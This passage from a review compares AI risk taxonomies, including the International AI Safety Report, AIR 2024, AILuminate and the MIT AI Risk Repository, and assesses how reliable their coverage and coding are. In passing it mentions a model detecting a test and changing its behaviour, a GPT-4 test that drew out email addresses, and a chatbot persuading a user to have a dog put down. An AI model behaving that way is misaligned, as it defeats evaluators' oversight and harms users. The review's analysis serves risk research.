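Governments at the summit also began what became the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and separately listed "cross-cutting risk factors," or conditions that contribute to several risks. The distinction is useful because a condition such as competition between developers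 can make many harms more likely without being a harm itself. The Domain Taxonomy puts both in one list, with competitive dynamics as a subdomain alongside the harms.

The interim report's rule for including a risk was almost the reverse of NIST's. To give a comprehensive overview, it covered some forms of misuse even though the evidence suggested they might not currently be serious. That is sensible for governments that disagree about which dangers are real, since they can't use a review to settle a dispute about a risk it leaves out. But it means that a risk can appear in the report without having been found serious.

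The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept the three groups. The second edition, published in February 2026, also kept them but listed far fewer risks.

| Group | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
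| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labor market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labor market; human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks," which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to focus on the most uncertain questions and complement a new United Nations scientific panel that considers AI's wider effects. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment because of this division of labor, not because anyone had found them less harmful. If the repository's team adds the 2026 edition, a simple count could give the false impression that international experts had become less worried about privacy.

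*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a system-safety response to the 2025 edition, criticizes the three groups, pointing out that reliability is related to safety but not the same. Readers would have trouble finding Critch and Russell's production web under "malfunctions," because reliable tools cause the catastrophe in that scenario.

The report makes no policy recommendations. An advisory panel with members nominated by governments and international bodies comments on drafts, but the writers have full control of the text. For the 2026 edition, the countries represented on the panel included China and India but not the United States, which limits the report's claim to be a shared view. Short updates now appear between editions. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio explained that they are needed because the field moves too fast for one publication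 a year.

### Compliance, testing and risk management

*AI risk categorization decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, compares how governments and companies respond to the same AI risks. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, they reviewed AI regulations from the United States, the European Union and China, along with the policies of 16 leading developers, and used them to build a taxonomy of more than 300 risk categories.

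AIR 2024 collects the risks that authorities and companies have already written rules about, whereas Weidinger and colleagues asked what could go wrong with a language model. People can only follow a rule if it specifies what they must not do, so AIR 2024 is far more detailed than NIST's 12 headings. Because it relies on existing rules, it also omits any danger that nobody has regulated yet, however serious.

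The repository omits much of that detail. AIR 2024 was one of 13 documents added in December 2024, which together contributed only about 300 risk entries. The team therefore cannot have copied every category from AIR 2024, and probably took only the broader ones. A compliance officer can use the repository to find the taxonomy but would still need to consult the taxonomy itself.

AILuminate, the safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a stricter limit because it tests chatbots by sending them prompts and assessing the answers. Each of its hazard categories must be something that a prompt can bring out. Instructions for committing a crime are easy to recognize in a transcript, unlike unemployment or a race between companies that neglect safety. A buyer can use a good score as evidence of what a chatbot will write on request, but not of the product's wider effects.

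The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing organization Concordia AI published in 2025, is for developers of general-purpose AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes it as having six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. The first stage lists only four types of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. A short list is enough because most of the work comes later, when a developer decides how much risk is acceptable and what to do if a model exceeds that level.

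These four types are close to the three groups of the *International AI Safety Report*, except that loss of control is separate from accidents. This distinction matters because better testing on unfamiliar data may prevent many accidents, but it offers less protection against a model that detects the test and changes its behavior.

Many leading developers have their own safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not among the repository's 74 sources, and Slattery and colleagues mention developers' plans only as an example of documents that may "address relatively few risks." This is a fair warning to anyone who expects a plan to cover every risk from a company's products, but it is a weaker criticism of the plans themselves, because a company can address a few severe risks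 thoroughly or list dozens without committing to act on any of them.

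## Where the frameworks differ and what the repository adds

Slattery and colleagues argue that earlier classifications are uncoordinated and hard to compare. One framework may use "privacy" for a model leaking personal data, while another uses it for state surveillance. They found few systematic reviews that might have resolved this, and each was limited to one type of AI. Hagendorff's 2024 review, *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, covers only generative AI. A 2023 review by McLean and colleagues covers only artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

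The complaint about vocabulary is sound, and the repository addresses it by putting leaks under "privacy and security" and surveillance under "malicious actors and misuse". Someone interested in privacy has to look in both categories, but each covers one kind of privacy problem.

The complaint about reviews is weaker, because a review of one type of AI can still cover a wide range of harms. Hagendorff's review has entries in all seven domains and 14 of the 24 subdomains in the repository's coding, one more subdomain than the DeepMind taxonomy that the Domain Taxonomy is based on. The review by McLean and colleagues has entries in only four.

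### How much each framework covers

The median source framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, meaning it has at least one coded entry in each of the eight. Individual frameworks cover between one and 20. In August 2024, when there were 23 subdomains, frameworks covered 34% of them on average and 70% at most. The 31 documents added since then have raised the maximum to 83% but hardly changed the typical figure.

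*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), a paper by Gipiškis and colleagues meant to support standards for general-purpose AI, has the highest score. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Uuk and colleagues, ties for second with a Stanford report on regulation. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas*, a website, also scores well. The table compares the Gipiškis, Uuk and IBM frameworks with those from the earlier sections.

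| Framework | Subdomains covered | Examples of subdomains without an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Gipiškis (2024) | 20 | Unequal performance; AI welfare |
| Uuk (2025) | 18 | Loss of privacy; toxic content; fraud |
| IBM (2025) | 16 | Weapons and cyberattacks; AI pursuing its own goals |
| Weidinger (2023) | 15 | Attacks on AI systems; competitive dynamics |
| TC260 (2024) | 15 | Concentration of power; environmental harm |
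| Weidinger (2022) | 13 | Attacks on AI systems; everything in domain 7 |
| AIR 2024 | 11 | False information; everything in domain 7 |
| NIST (2024) | 10 | Attacks on AI systems; inequality and worse jobs |
| Hendrycks (2023) | 6 | Discrimination; loss of privacy |
| Critch and Russell (2023) | 4 | Discrimination; AI pursuing its own goals |

Many of the gaps follow from a document's purpose. For example, Uuk and colleagues wrote about systemic risks, and most of the six subdomains they do not cover concern harm to individuals.

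According to the repository's coding, three of the highest-scoring documents, Gipiškis, Uuk and IBM, together have entries in all 24 subdomains. Someone who only wants a complete set of headings could therefore read those three instead of all 74, although it took the repository's comparison to identify them.

The most common subdomains are unfair discrimination (63% of frameworks); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%); and loss of privacy and lack of capability or robustness (56% each). The least common are AI welfare (3%), multi-agent risks (7%), and unequal performance and pollution of the information ecosystem (16% each).

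Counting entries instead of documents ranks the subdomains differently. Toxic content accounts for 8% of all entries, and no other subdomain has a larger share, but only a third of the frameworks mention it. A few documents divide it into many headings. The share of documents is the better guide to how widely people recognize a risk, though neither figure measures how serious the risk is.

### One disinformation campaign in four schemes

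Suppose a political campaign uses a language model to send thousands of voters a false election date, with each message adapted to its recipient.

Weidinger and colleagues would class this as a malicious use, under their heading on making disinformation cheaper and more effective. In their account, AI lowers the cost of an old practice, and they marked the risk as already observed. They sort falsehoods by intent, so a chatbot's accidental error about the same date would belong in another part of their taxonomy.

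Hendrycks and colleagues also put disinformation under malicious use. They focus on catastrophe, so a single campaign matters to them mainly as an early example of manipulation on a far larger scale. This approach draws attention to how disinformation could escalate but offers little help to an official responding to a current campaign.

NIST's heading, information integrity, would suit that official better because it concerns the content. The official can trace where the messages came from before finding out who sent them or why. The heading is less helpful for deciding how to deter the sender.

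The repository puts the campaign under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Slattery and colleagues use AI-generated disinformation as an example of a risk that belongs in two domains, misinformation and malicious use, but their coders had to choose one. Someone who filters the database for misinformation will therefore miss entries on deliberate campaigns. The label does bring together entries from about half of the frameworks, and the Causal Taxonomy shows broad agreement about the cause. In this subdomain, 72% of entries attribute the risk to humans and 89% describe the harm as intentional. The differences in emphasis between Weidinger, Hendrycks and NIST appear only in the quotations attached to each entry, so the label is useful for finding the originals but is a poor substitute for reading them.

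### Harms, causes and mechanisms

How a scheme classifies the disinformation example depends on whether it sorts by what happened or by why it happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds the same division among taxonomies of AI incidents, and places the repository's Causal Taxonomy and Domain Taxonomy on opposite sides of it.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the AI auditing firm Eticas, argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that two groups are too few. They separate risks, the mechanisms through which risks appear, and causes. They write that most taxonomies mix all three, listing "dataset bias" beside "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity." An auditor has to measure the outcome, test for the mechanism and recommend a change to the cause, so a list that mixes them is hard to use.

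Their main example is the leak of personal information. In a published test of an early version of GPT-4, researchers put email addresses into the model's input and checked whether it would reveal them. It never did when simply asked, but it revealed them in 51% of trials after seeing one example of a model disclosing such data, and in 84% after seeing three. Galdon Clavell and colleagues judge leaks of data memorized in training more strictly, because a user who typed in an address at least knows that the model has it. They assign their worst severity grade when a model reveals 60% of the data in its input or 30% of the data it memorized in training.

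The repository has one subdomain for both kinds of leak, so an auditor can learn from it that leaks matter but not how to test for them. This objection is fair because Slattery and colleagues recommend the subdomains as a structure for audits. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also complain that the repository's hundreds of entries are overwhelming for someone planning an audit. That complaint is less fair because an auditor would start from the 24 subdomains. The critics also have a commercial interest in the comparison. Eticas publishes its categories but keeps most of its testing methods private, and it had run its full procedure on examples from only two of its five core areas.

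### Reported incidents and predicted risks

Unlike the repository, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers only "existing" risks, meaning those that have already caused harm. The researchers took 499 generative AI incidents from two public databases. Two of them practiced on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two affected groups of people, and every contributing failure.

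Malicious use was the most common failure, occurring in 198 incidents. Problematic collection or use of data contributed to 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI to 80, and false statements by a model to 56. Most incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as a person depicted in fake pornography. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harm was not malicious and fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI.

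Li and colleagues' results also differ from the pattern in the repository. Malicious use contributed to 40% of the incidents, whereas deliberate human acts after deployment account for 18% of the repository's entries. The two figures measure different things, and neither is a good estimate of how often AI causes harm. Incident counts depend on what gets reported. Fake videos of famous people attract reporters, but companies have little reason to publicize failures they discover in testing, and harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of skills, have no single event to report. When a report left the damage unclear, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case, as with a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down.

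The incident approach also omits, by design, harms that have not happened yet. The repository's coders found entries from Li and colleagues in 15 subdomains, but none on AI pursuing its own goals or on dangerous capabilities. That limit is reasonable for someone deciding what to fix now, but it would make the approach a poor basis for preparing for a rare disaster.

Still, most of the repository's categories describe things that have happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. It found 22 of the 24 subdomains among the incidents it could match to companies. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compared the subdomains with a taxonomy built from Reddit posts. AI welfare had no counterpart in the Reddit taxonomy, and the nearest match for competitive dynamics was exaggerated marketing by AI companies. People post complaints about problems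 they encounter, and they seldom experience a race between laboratories directly.

Li and colleagues find the Causal Taxonomy's categories coarse and point out that it does not record who is harmed. The coarseness matters for one incident in their data, in which lawyers submitted court documents containing cases that a chatbot had invented. The incident required both the model's false statement and the lawyers' failure to check it, and Li and colleagues recorded both. The Causal Taxonomy allows only one answer, so a coder has to attribute the incident to the human or the AI, or choose "other."

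Slattery and colleagues concede the first point, writing that many risks emerge from interactions between people and AI and that assigning a risk to one or the other is a simplification. They make a similar concession about timing, because developers now retrain and update models continuously after release. They don't list the missing information about victims as a limitation.

The two projects have also influenced each other, so they did not reach all of their points of agreement independently. Li and colleagues used the Causal Taxonomy to think of possible failures and a DeepMind taxonomy as one basis for their list of harms. The repository then added their paper as a source framework in December 2025.

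### What counts as a risk

Slattery and colleagues report that only 12 of the 74 documents explicitly define risk. The definitions fall into four groups.

| Meaning of "risk" | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability or likelihood combined with severity or consequences | 7 | NIST (2024) |
| Effect of uncertainty on objectives | 2 | Steimers and Schneider (2022) |
| Hazard × exposure × vulnerability | 1 | Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) |
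| The bad outcome itself, in one case with the faults behind it | 2 | The UK government's discussion paper (2023) |

The count of 12 is at least one too low because it omits Li and colleagues, whose paper is in the set and defines risk as "the magnitude and likelihood of harm."

The choice of definition affects what a person would do about a risk. If risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability, vaccines reduce the risk from a model that can help design a pathogen, even though the model stays the same. If risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, the risk depends on whose objectives count, and a company could list a fall in its own sales. If risk means the bad outcome itself, an outbreak is a risk however unlikely it is.

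Slattery and colleagues use a broad definition of risk from the Society for Risk Analysis, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. This lets them include documents that disagree with one another. The most common definition, used by NIST and six others, also includes probability and severity. The database records neither, so by that definition it lists things that could go wrong without estimating the size of the risk. Slattery and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament on existential risks as an example of how to estimate it.

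Some of their practical advice goes further than the data support. They suggest that regulators could use technical standards for the 42% of risks that come from the actions of AI systems, but that figure is a share of database entries and would change if one long document listed its harms in fewer entries. They also write that their mapping reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where risks are well understood and manageable. The database can't be used to identify such areas because it doesn't include severity or evidence about remedies.

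### How reliable the comparison is

The coverage scores favor documents that sort risks by harm. Slattery and colleagues give two examples of causal frameworks: TASRA, which covers four subdomains, and a 2023 paper by Kilian and colleagues, which covers two. Yampolskiy's grid covers four. A cause such as diffusion of responsibility can lead to many kinds of harm, but the coder has to choose one subdomain for it. The 2022 DeepMind taxonomy covers 13 subdomains, partly because the Domain Taxonomy was developed from it. If the team had started from a list of catastrophic risks, the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues would probably have scored much higher.

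Other documents score low because their subjects are narrow. Hammond and colleagues' report on interactions between AI systems covers one subdomain, and a long survey of research on aligning AI with human intentions covers three. Slattery and colleagues say that partial coverage may leave significant gaps in risk assessment. An organization that relied on one such document alone would have those gaps, but the narrow scope is not a defect in the document. A high score doesn't prove quality either, since one sentence on a subject can count as much as a chapter.

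The rule of one subdomain per entry also lowers some scores. The repository records no NIST entry for attacks on AI systems or for unequal performance across groups, although NIST's headings on information security and bias cover both. The coders apparently filed those headings under other subdomains, so NIST's score of 10 should arguably be 12. *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of AI incidents from news reports, avoids this problem by applying the repository's domains but allowing several for each incident.

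One reviewer coded each entry and discussed it with the team when necessary. The paper reports independent checks by two reviewers only for the choice of documents, where they agreed on 21 of 23 trial abstracts and on every document in a sample of full texts. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that extracting and coding everything twice would have reduced the risk of error. Of the 1,725 entries, 219 have no code in the Domain Taxonomy.

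*Whose Risks Count?* offers some indirect evidence on whether others can apply the categories consistently. Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently assigned incidents to the 24 subdomains. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.88 and 0.90, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests the definitions are clear enough to apply to incidents. The result is weaker evidence about the database, because the models did not classify the repository's own entries, and two models from one company may make the same mistakes. Human auditors at Eticas matched a single risk, worse outcomes for protected groups, to both unfair discrimination and unequal performance, so the line between those two subdomains may be hard to draw.

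The 7% figure for multi-agent risks needs the most caution, because it can't support the claim that earlier authors rarely considered the problem. The supplement numbers the documents in the order they joined the database, and the only five with entries on multi-agent risks are numbers 61, 62, 63, 72 and 73. The team added this subdomain late, and Slattery and colleagues don't mention going back to recode the earlier documents. At least two of those documents discuss the subject. Critch and Russell describe a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "flash war" in which two military systems provoke each other. Both stories illustrate broader headings, so the coders may have had good reasons to put those headings under other subdomains.

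Some of the repository's authors also helped write its sources. Peter Slattery and Risto Uuk co-wrote the taxonomy of systemic risks that shares second place, and Stephen Casper co-wrote the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and a 2024 research agenda on language models. The repository paper's declaration of interests mentions two other authors' jobs at a company that evaluates AI risks, but not these connections. Experts in a small field often work together, and nothing suggests that the team favored these documents. But the overlap matters for rare categories. Only two documents have entries on AI welfare, and one of them is the taxonomy that Slattery and Uuk co-wrote.

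### What other people use it for

In *Naming the unseen*, an analysis for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Previtali and Furtado welcome the repository as a "meta-framework" for a fragmented field. The best support for this view is that other researchers use its categories to connect different kinds of material. *Whose Risks Count?* applies the same 24 labels to reports of harm and to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so it can check whether a company discloses the types of risk that have already led to harm from its products. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, offers the repository's taxonomies alongside others. Eticas criticizes the repository but links its own categories to the repository's taxonomies.

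As the repository becomes more widely used, its categories can also displace those of its source frameworks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) credits Yampolskiy with the classification by entity, intent and timing, which Slattery's team developed.
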